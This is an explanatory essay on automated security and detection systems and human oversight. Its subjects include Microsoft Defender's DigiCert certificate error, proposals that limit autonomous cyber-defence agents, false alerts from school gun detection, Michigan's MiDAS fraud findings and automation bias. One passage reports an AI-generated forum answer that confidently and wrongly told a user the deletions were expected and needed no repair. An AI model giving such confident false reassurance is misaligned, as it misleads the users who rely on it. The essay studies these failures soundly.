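As an invented example, suppose 1 in 10,000 computers is under attack on a given day. An email alert is 10 times as likely on an attacked computer as on a safe one, an unusual sign-in 20 times and mass renaming of files 100 times. If the three alerts are independent, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 20,000, raising its probability to 67%. A connection to a server known to belong to criminals, 200 times as likely during an attack, would raise it to 99.8%. But an employee setting up a new office abroad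 has an innocent reason to sign in from there and to move files. If the sign-in therefore adds no evidence beyond the renaming, the probability after the first three alerts is only 9%.

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, has a feature called *automatic attack disruption* that scores incidents in a more elaborate way. Microsoft says it combines signals from devices, accounts, email and online applications, using several kinds of machine learning, including neural networks and small language models. The software then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and acts on them:

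| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious device |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks a malicious address that belongs to a device Defender doesn't manage |
| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts a compromised device off from most of the network for a limited time |
| Disable user | Suspends a compromised account |
| Contain user | Temporarily blocks an account's activity on protected devices but leaves the account itself enabled |

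A preview is a version that customers can use before the general release. An isolated device stays connected to the security services, so staff can still investigate it and end the isolation remotely.

Nobody has to approve these actions. An administrator could easily misunderstand this, because Defender lets companies set the level of automation for each group of devices, and one level is called "semi". According to Microsoft's set-up instructions, attack disruption still acts without approval at that level. To prevent it, an administrator has to choose "no automated response" for the group or exclude particular accounts, devices or addresses. Microsoft advises against doing either widely, because an attacker could use whatever Defender does not act on.

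Staff can undo every action, but Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, because releasing a device too early could let the attacker continue. Other software could also undo an action too early. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, and it could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled during an attack.

### Why security teams automate the response

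D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, which appears to reprint an older Microsoft post, gives the main argument for speed. Microsoft looked at dozens of ransomware cases and concluded that once an attacker starts deploying ransomware, an analyst has less than 20 minutes to stop it. Microsoft sells the automatic alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this figure.

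Even so, a few minutes' delay can matter a lot. Suppose ransomware encrypts 1,000 computers over 20 minutes, at a steady 50 a minute. An automatic response after one minute saves 950 of them. An analyst who takes 15 minutes to notice the alert, understand it and act saves 250. If the attack comes at night with nobody on duty, the company loses all 1,000.

AI may shorten the time further. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, write that generative AI is narrowing the gaps between discovering a weakness, exploiting it and responding. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that attackers and defenders are both using autonomous agents more. Both papers state this as background and don't measure the change. But if attackers could encrypt the same 1,000 computers in five minutes, the analyst would save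 none of them, while the automatic response would still save 800.

Automation also gives attackers a new opportunity, because forged signals can turn an automatic defence against legitimate users.

### What "99% confidence" means

Microsoft says it keeps confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, based on data from live use. By confidence it means precision, or predictive value, so at most 1 in 100 containments should be a mistake. Microsoft decides which detections were true by combining expert judgement with machine-learning output and correlated signals, so this check may sometimes also misclassify an innocent event that the detector flagged.

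The figure is also an average. If 9,000 incidents are each 99.9% certain and another 1,000 are each 91% certain, acting on all of them is right about 99% of the time, but 9 in every 100 actions in the less certain group affect someone who did nothing wrong.

High precision also doesn't show how many attacks Defender fails to stop. Suppose needlessly isolating a laptop costs €500 in lost work, and leaving it connected during a real attack costs €500,000. The action threshold is then 0.1%. For a server that runs an online shop, where a needless isolation might cost €50,000, the threshold is still only 9%. A company with these costs would want Defender to act on much weaker evidence than it does now.

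Microsoft has reasons to be stricter than that. Customers who lose a day's work to a false alarm may exclude their devices, leaving them without automatic protection in a real attack. A bad detector would also make the same mistake at many companies at once. But a stricter rule leaves more real attacks for analysts to stop by themselves, and Microsoft says they seldom have time.

To reduce false positives, Microsoft first runs new detectors in *audit mode*, in which a detector records the action it would have taken but doesn't take it. Detectors that do well enough are released to customers gradually, and staff watch around the clock for unusual behaviour. Audit mode can reveal that a detector fires too often on ordinary activity, but only if that activity occurs during the test period. A file migration that a company carries out once every three years might not.

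### The Defender error of 30 April to 3 May 2026

The chain of events started with a missed detection at DigiCert, a company that issues the digital certificates computers use to check that a website or program is genuine. On 2 April 2026, attackers used DigiCert's customer support chat to send staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. The security company ThreatLocker reports in *DigiCert compromise precedes widespread Microsoft Defender false positives* that security software quarantined the file on one support computer but not on another. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), an update to the incident report explains that the security product CrowdStrike "was not installed or configured" on the second computer.

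From there the attackers reached an internal portal and obtained 27 *code-signing certificates* in the names of real companies. A program signed with one looks as though the named company made it, and criminals used some of them to sign malware. DigiCert revoked all 27 within a day of discovering the problem, along with 33 others that it couldn't confirm were in their owners' hands. More than half of the revocations were therefore precautions, which seems reasonable because an innocent owner could get a new certificate, while a criminal with a valid one could do a lot of harm.

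Microsoft added rules to its Defender antivirus software to catch malware connected with the breach. As Underhill (2026) explains in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, the detection logic was too broad and also matched DigiCert's *root certificates*. Windows stores root certificates from companies it trusts and accepts other certificates if a chain of signatures links them to one of these roots. Removing a root because of sixty bad certificates also removes the basis for trusting all the legitimate certificates that depend on it.

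Defender flagged two of these roots as a trojan, a type of malware, and deleted them from some computers. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware* says that virtually every Windows computer has both. Hardly any of those computers were infected, so a match was almost no evidence of an attack. Testing the rule on a few ordinary Windows machines should have revealed the problem.

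The fault was in Defender's antivirus software, where a single rule can trigger an action, and not in automatic attack disruption, so Microsoft's 99% figure for containment doesn't cover it. The difference matters for judging the design, though probably not to an office worker whose computer stops trusting a website. A system that required several kinds of evidence would probably not have acted on the certificates alone.

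Sources disagree about when the error began. ThreatLocker and most press reports blame an update of 30 April, while Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* blames two updates of 3 May. Complaints multiplied on 3 May, a Sunday, which fits the later date better, although the first detections may have gone unnoticed. Two threads on Microsoft's help forum, Sandlund (2026), *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, and Hussain (2026), *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, record how users worked out what was happening:

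| Time on 3 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:33 | A user asks whether the alert is a false positive |
| 11:54 | An AI-generated answer tells another user that the deletions are expected |
| 12:38 | A third user finds one of the deleted certificates on DigiCert's official list |
| 14:03 | A fourth notes that two other security products have raised no alert |
| 15:14 | A volunteer moderator reports that a new update fixes the problem |
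| 16:11 | Microsoft notifies business customers |

The AI-generated answer appeared 19 seconds after the question. It wrongly said that Defender had removed a trojan and cleaned up after it, and that the customer didn't need to repair anything. Its only evidence of a trojan was Defender's own alert. The users who got it right checked DigiCert's list and the other two products, which the faulty rule could not have affected.

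Seeing the same alert on several computers was misleading too, because all of them had received the same rule. Censys' *Microsoft: DigiCert Root Certificates Are Malware?* describes people who saw the alert on several machines at nearly the same time and couldn't clear it with repeated scans, which looks like a spreading infection.

Without the roots, affected computers could no longer verify some secure connections and signed programs. Notebookcheck reports that some administrators spent hours troubleshooting failing services before they found the cause, and that others reinstalled Windows entirely. Those who chose to reinstall had a serious alert and no easy way to check it, so they treated it as true and did more damage to their own systems than Defender had. There seems to be no public count of affected computers.

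The corrected update stopped the false detections and restored the certificates. In a DigiCert statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) told customers that they only needed to keep Defender up to date. That was harder for organisations that restrict updates, whose administrators had to check the certificates by hand. Some users still reported the alert on a later version than the one meant to fix it.

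Microsoft had a good reason to hurry, because malware signed with the stolen certificates was already in use. But DigiCert had already revoked the certificates, and a few more hours of testing would probably have reduced customers' protection only slightly. Microsoft could also have had Defender quarantine suspicious programs but only raise an alert about certificates. The same mistake would then have caused confusion without breaking anything.

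Another safeguard would be to require a person's approval before Defender deletes any root certificate that Microsoft supplies with Windows. Malware sometimes adds its own root certificate so that a computer will trust fake websites, but Defender could still remove that certificate at once because Microsoft didn't supply it. The rule would cause a delay only if a supplied certificate had to be removed, and Microsoft would presumably want someone to review that decision anyway.

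Airlock Digital says Microsoft promised a preliminary and a final report on the incident. Neither seems to be public, so it isn't clear what testing the rule had gone through.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update contained new instructions for detecting attacks, and CrowdStrike's software crashed while processing them, which crashed Windows. The software hadn't mistaken anything for an attack or tried to isolate a machine, though people often mention the outage as an example of security software overreacting. Kang and colleagues draw the same distinction, and cite the outage only to show that security tools can interrupt the services they protect.

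A more accurate detector or a higher action threshold would therefore have made no difference in 2024, although either might have prevented the DigiCert error. Recovery was also harder in 2024. Defender could restore the certificates through another update, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download one, so staff had to repair them individually.

Releasing updates in stages helps against both kinds of fault. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have received the new protection an hour later. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would stage such updates.

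A missing certificate is harder to notice than a crash. If the Defender error began on 30 April, three days passed before complaints became widespread, so an hour's trial on a few customers' machines might have revealed nothing unless Microsoft was checking what the rule deleted. If it began on 3 May, users noticed within hours, and a staged release could have spared most of them.

### A proposal for limited autonomy

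Companies are starting to use AI agents to help investigate and respond to attacks. Kang and colleagues propose a set of limits for these agents called SecODD, which borrows an idea from self-driving cars. A carmaker declares the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads or weather. A company would similarly declare which systems an agent may act on, when, with what kinds of data and by what means.

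In the example, the agent may isolate a test machine without approval, but two people must approve before it isolates a service that customers use. Strong evidence of ransomware could temporarily allow the agent to isolate an important machine that it would normally have to leave alone.

The proposal sorts agents into three groups by what they are allowed to do. The first group only gives advice. The second may take reversible actions without approval, such as quarantining one computer, as long as staff have rehearsed undoing them. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses that permission until staff have tested it again. The third may take actions with serious consequences, such as cancelling passwords throughout a company, but two people must approve any that affect accounts or customers.

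Kang and colleagues also want companies to measure human oversight by using records of how quickly staff responded to earlier alerts to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the agent in time. If staff had responded within the time limit to only 60 of the last 100 alerts, for instance, the company would know not to rely on them. This estimate is more informative than a rule that only requires a person to be able to intervene.

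Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two imaginary failures. In one, staff are carrying out an approved migration that renames thousands of files on an important server. An agent mistakes the renaming for ransomware and isolates the machine, which interrupts a service that customers use. Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and would limit the agent to giving advice whenever it has no current information about planned changes.

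The second requirement would probably help more in this case. A migration can produce several signs of ransomware at once, such as mass renaming and heavy disk use, so two signs could have the same innocent cause. A schedule of planned work would explain both. A real attack would also continue while the agent waits for a second sign. At 50 computers a minute, as in the earlier example, a two-minute wait would lose 100 computers.

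In the other failure, a computer's clock drifts after maintenance, and the temporary codes that employees use to sign in stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed sign-ins for an attack and cancels everyone's credentials. Requiring two approvals is easy to defend here, because locking out a whole company can do as much harm as many attacks would. The proposal also gives the agent milder options, such as limiting sign-in attempts or asking for further proof of identity, which slow an attacker without stopping everyone's work.

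Kang and colleagues worked through on paper what their rules would require in each scenario, and they say the results don't measure how a working security team would perform. The framework may be sensible, but these exercises don't show how many false isolations it would prevent, or how many real attacks would get further while an agent waited for permission.

### A system tested on recorded attacks

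Zhang and colleagues tested their system, C-MADF, on data. The system makes an agent complete set stages of investigation before it can take a disruptive action. One AI agent argues for responding to a threat, and a more cautious one looks for innocent explanations. If they disagree too much, or if the system's score for the quality of its evidence and explanation is too low, the system refers the case to a person.

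The test used CICIoT2023, a public dataset of harmless and malicious activity recorded on internet-connected devices. C-MADF had a false positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier detection methods that the researchers tuned and ran on the same data. It detected 96.1% of the attacks, and 99.7% of its detections were correct. The researchers kept related records together so that no method could be trained on one part of an attack and tested on the rest.

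The 99.7% depends heavily on how common attacks were in the test. Judging by the three rates, the test had about six attack records for every harmless one. On a network where 1 record in 10,000 belongs to an attack, only about 1 in 190 of the same detector's detections would be correct. C-MADF would still raise far fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with, but a company that let it isolate a machine on every detection would soon have most of its machines isolated.

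Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding a check which can only veto disruptive actions never increases the number of needless ones. This is true of any veto, however bad, because it can only block actions. For the same reason, a veto can never reduce the number of attacks the system fails to stop. It is more useful to know how many responses to real attacks a veto blocks for each needless one. This can be partly measured on recorded data, but recordings don't show how attackers would change tactics after a response or how much work employees would lose when the system makes a mistake.

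Microsoft's 99% looks similar to C-MADF's 99.7%, but it comes from live networks, so it already accounts for how rare attacks are. Outsiders can check C-MADF's result against a public data set, but Microsoft's customers have to take the company's figure on trust.

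## AI gun detection in schools: a cancelled alert that still brought armed police

Human review of an alert prevents a needless response only if nobody can start the response without the reviewer's approval. On 20 October 2025, software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps in a student's hand for a gun. Safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen.

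### From a camera image to a police call

AI gun detection usually runs on a school's existing cameras. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes how the software labels each object in a video frame, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and sends images of suspected guns to people for review. It can only find a gun that a camera can see, so a pistol inside a rucksack won't set it off.

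Baltimore County Public Schools introduced a gun detection system from the Virginia company Omnilert in 2023 and connected it to about 7,000 cameras. Omnilert advertises automatic responses such as locking doors and notifying police, but the county's procedure has people review each detection first. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image, and if they think it shows a gun, they forward it to the school system's safety staff with a short video and the camera's location. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it.

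The county's procedure included human review, but the system also sent alerts to people who had no part in that review. The school system says these notifications were "for awareness purposes". Maryland's Inspector General for Education counted 15 recipients of the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

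Allen was outside the school with three friends, waiting for a lift home after football practice. The dispatch time in this table comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students*, and the other times come from the school system:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert alert goes out for review |
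| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers made him kneel and cuffed his hands behind his back. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he told a local television station, in a report reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). According to The Baltimore Banner, body-camera footage shows officers with guns drawn detaining the whole group and searching one of them. The students allege that officers handcuffed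 and searched all four, and that one officer told them, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

### How the cancellation got lost

Smith received the alert as a text message. According to the inspector general, she opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily miss. Smith said she noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her officers had cleared the grounds.

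The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, instead says Smith overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*. The inspector general's explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on what Smith said about herself, and no court has yet tested either version.

People had already acted on ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert when it was cancelled in December 2025. At Kenwood, Smith made her report 11 minutes after the alert was correctly cancelled. That was plenty of time to inform her, but the original alert still looked live when she opened it.

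By the time the report reached the officers, it described a suspicious person with a weapon and left out both the software and the three people who had rejected its detection. According to the lawsuit, the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked for the police department, so the department also already had the correct assessment. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, which would include the ten police recipients. Nobody seems to have checked with any of them before sending officers. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

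### "The system worked as intended"

The school system and Omnilert said afterwards that the technology worked as intended. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program was supposed to raise an alert so that people could take a look, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*. The Baltimore Banner reported that police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Each statement covers one part of the response, and the failure was in passing information between the parts.

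Omnilert apologised in November 2026, after the students sued. It said that what happened to them "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

People who have seen the image disagree about what the object looks like. Omnilert's spokesman said that most people would still take it for a gun because of the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

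Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Software that doesn't consider race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, so comparing false alerts by race would provide stronger evidence. Davis also asked whether Smith would have called for police if the boys had been white, and no one can determine that by examining the software.

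### Two false alerts a day

Even at a hypothetical rate of one false alert per camera every ten years, a district with 7,000 cameras would get 700 false alerts a year, or about two a day. Visible guns are so rare in schools that most alerts would be false, just as most detections were in the earlier base-rate calculation.

The real figures for Baltimore County are less exact. The inspector general found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Engel claims there are 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted produces a false alert about once every two years on average.

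WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' complaint cites the inspector general's figure as proof that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. This slightly overstates what the figure shows, because an alert that didn't need police may still have correctly detected something that looks like a gun.

The number of false positives depends heavily on how a district defines the term. Jason Stoddard, director of school safety in Charles County, another Maryland district with Omnilert, says there have been none. But he also describes sending principals pictures of students the system has flagged, and contacting parents if the children were playing with toy weapons. He apparently counts a toy gun as a true detection, though it would be a false positive for a district deciding whether to send armed police.

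The complaint also says the Kenwood alert had a 90% confidence rating. If alerts usually have similar scores and fewer than 1% need police, the score can't be the probability that a student has a real gun.

### What the school system changed

In November 2025, the school system retrained its administrators and police partners. A principal concerned about an alert must now contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police agreed to remind school resource officers of their after-hours procedures.

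The inspector general couldn't confirm that administrators had received the in-person training reportedly given before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance records. The office recommended training twice a year and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. It also told the safety department to review how many people receive the alerts. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations.

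Each additional recipient is another person who might act on a cancelled alert. Suppose each of 15 recipients does so once in every 10,000 cancelled alerts. With 700 false alerts a year, police would respond to about one a year. With three recipients, they would respond to about one every five years.

Charles County already sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," Stoddard says. But a few minutes' delay in telling a principal about a real gun also delays the principal's efforts to protect students. The school system could avoid some of that delay by continuing to alert principals and displaying the word "cancelled" across the image in any cancelled alert. With training, people would still have to remember to look for a second message, which is hard to do while looking at what seems to be a student with a gun.

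TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the school system still uses Omnilert in all its schools. Eberhart's *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (2026) reports that the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school system and several officials on 17 November 2026. The students want damages and a court order to stop the schools using the system until training and procedures improve.

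### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software from the Pennsylvania company ZeroEyes misidentified a clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes analysts at a monitoring centre confirm each detection before notifying the school or the police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun* that this check apparently failed.

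The principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to speak to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". This suggests that the student had been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the pose may explain both the software's error and the analyst's. The analyst may also have had very little time, as Undark reports that the process, from capturing an image to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds.

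Omnilert's monitoring staff made a similar mistake at Kenwood, but the school system's reviewers caught it. A better way of passing on cancellations would not have helped in Florida, because nobody cancelled the alert in time.

### A gun the cameras didn't see in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alert.

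Omnilert told Undark that the student had not brandished the gun within view of "cameras running visual gun detection". This leaves open whether a camera without the software could have captured the gun. Omnilert has since recommended that schools enable detection on all eligible cameras. Running detection on more cameras would give the software more chances to detect a weapon, but also to raise a false alert. Lowering the score needed for an alert would not have helped in Nashville if the gun never appeared in an image that the software examined.

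Critics of the school's security said metal detectors would probably have found the gun. Scanners at the door can detect hidden weapons, but they also have high error rates. In Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, 27 high schools use walk-through scanners from Evolv. About 30% of 14,000 entries each morning set them off, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

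Schools can tolerate that many false alerts because each one leads to a bag check rather than a police response. Evolv's scanners also miss weapons. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through one and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products.

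### What vendors don't publish

Undark found little or no evidence that AI weapon detection has prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapon detection, says the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fake ones. Jacobs notes that the company has published little about its accuracy, its false positive rate or the threats it has helped stop. The district in Florida pays $250,000 for the service and would not disclose whether it has ever stopped a real threat. In Baltimore County, officials showed Councilman Julian Jones examples in which Omnilert had "helped prevent bad outcomes", but gave no details in their public statement.

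The systems may be useful despite this lack of evidence. School shootings are so rare that one district could use a good system for decades without a shooting to prevent. Vendors could still publish how many alerts they send and how many involve real guns, toy guns or neither. Schools could measure misses by having staff carry replica guns past the cameras on a day when the building is otherwise empty.

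Maryland has begun a two-year study of weapon detection in its public middle and high schools. The first phase recorded which systems each district uses, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The published reports will leave out details about individual schools and districts, so parents may not learn how well their own school's system works.

### Is a faster response worth the false alerts?

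Omnilert says it designed its software to show people anything that could be a firearm, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". When Baltimore County introduced the system, its head of school safety, April Lewis, argued that "seconds matter", according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023).

This is a good argument for software that raises many false alerts, provided each alert only leads someone to look at a picture. Looking takes a minute or two and can reveal a gun before anyone fires it. The argument is much weaker for sending armed police, who may injure or kill an innocent student.

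Suppose 1% of alerts show a real gun, and reviewers reject 99% of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones. If reviewers validate an alert, the probability of a real gun rises to 49%, and sending police is easy to defend. If they cancel it, the probability falls to about 1 in 2,000. Sending police after a cancellation would make sense only if ignoring a real gun were about 2,000 times as bad as a needless armed response.

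A district could save the two minutes by skipping the review, and two minutes is far too long in a shooting as fast as the one in Nashville. But Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) puts the number of campuses at 180, so 700 false alerts a year would mean about four needless police responses at each school. The time saved would help only if the gunman's weapon was visible to a camera well before he started shooting.

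Reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and in those cases Omnilert's rule that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled would be dangerous. A principal who recognises a gun that the reviewers missed should be able to call the police. She should also be able to see that three people have already looked at the picture and decided it was a bag of crisps.

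## Do human reviewers catch false detections?

The three people who reviewed the Kenwood alert judged it correctly, but other reviewers have done worse. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud based on a computer's findings. It later withdrew 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those an investigator had handled. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice from a machine and sometimes ignore good advice.

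### How a mismatch became a fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what people on benefits said they had earned with what employers said they had paid. If the figures differed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. Fraud requires intent, which the software had no means of judging, but if no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the state. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

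The claimant then owed the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. After 30 days without an appeal, MiDAS issued a demand for payment. If the claimant didn't pay, it triggered the interception of their tax refunds, and if those didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Her questionnaire had gone to an online account she had stopped checking because she no longer claimed benefits. Innocent people also fail to answer, so silence was weak evidence of fraud, just as a missing radio reply was weak evidence that the Tornado was a missile.

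The original mismatch could also be innocent. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report weekly earnings, so she divided each payment in half, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

The agency also sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. Her pay averages $500 a week, so she seems to have been working during the eight weeks when she truthfully reported no earnings.

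### What the state found when it checked

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind it: the state had rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The computer alone had decided these cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The final review appears in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

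| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, 2016: decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final, 2017: decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, 2017: flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. It upheld roughly 6,000 automatic findings and 12,600 investigated ones, so the agency still judged that some people had committed fraud. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than fraud.

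The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates may not be due to the investigators, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random. The investigated cases may have been stronger from the start. They also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so the staff had more information. And the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty. If investigators threw out 90 of every 100 false accusations, only the 10 they let through would appear in these figures.

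Many investigators may not have been exercising much judgement anyway. The court found that staff could apply the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. The agency's interim count, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals in the staff-handled cases to averaging quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A careful investigator who followed that rule would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. (Some of these people may really have committed fraud, because the agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures.)

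It can even be hard to tell whether a person was involved. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But in the records, those steps are labeled "batch", which means automatic processing, and they finished within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Staff did notice the pattern across many cases. According to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, they told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. An agency lawyer testified that his advice against the fraud rules "went unheeded". The agency had little financial reason to listen, since its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports.

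### What the courts decided

Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund while his appeal was pending. It declared its findings void nearly ten months after the accusation and later returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position could seek damages for a violation of due process, the right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes property.

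The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only about 3,000 people qualified, because the case covered people the state first collected money from on or after 9 March 2015. The University of Michigan (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the agency had used that figure for everyone in the cases under review, including people whose findings it upheld.

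In a separate federal case, an appeals court let a due-process claim proceed in 2019 (Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019)). In 2023 the court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like the agency's were inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and claims against two contractors were still pending (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

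### When the machine's advice is wrong

MiDAS can't show how an investigator would have judged the same case without the computer's flag. Experiments come closer to showing this because researchers can control the advice reviewers receive.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong:

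| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion.

Explanations of a model's output don't seem to help reviewers much. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Some got advice from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without an explanation, this advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Other clinicians were also shown which parts of the X-ray the model had used, which should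 have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

Training in AI did not stop doctors from being misled by its errors either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to check its output. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound.

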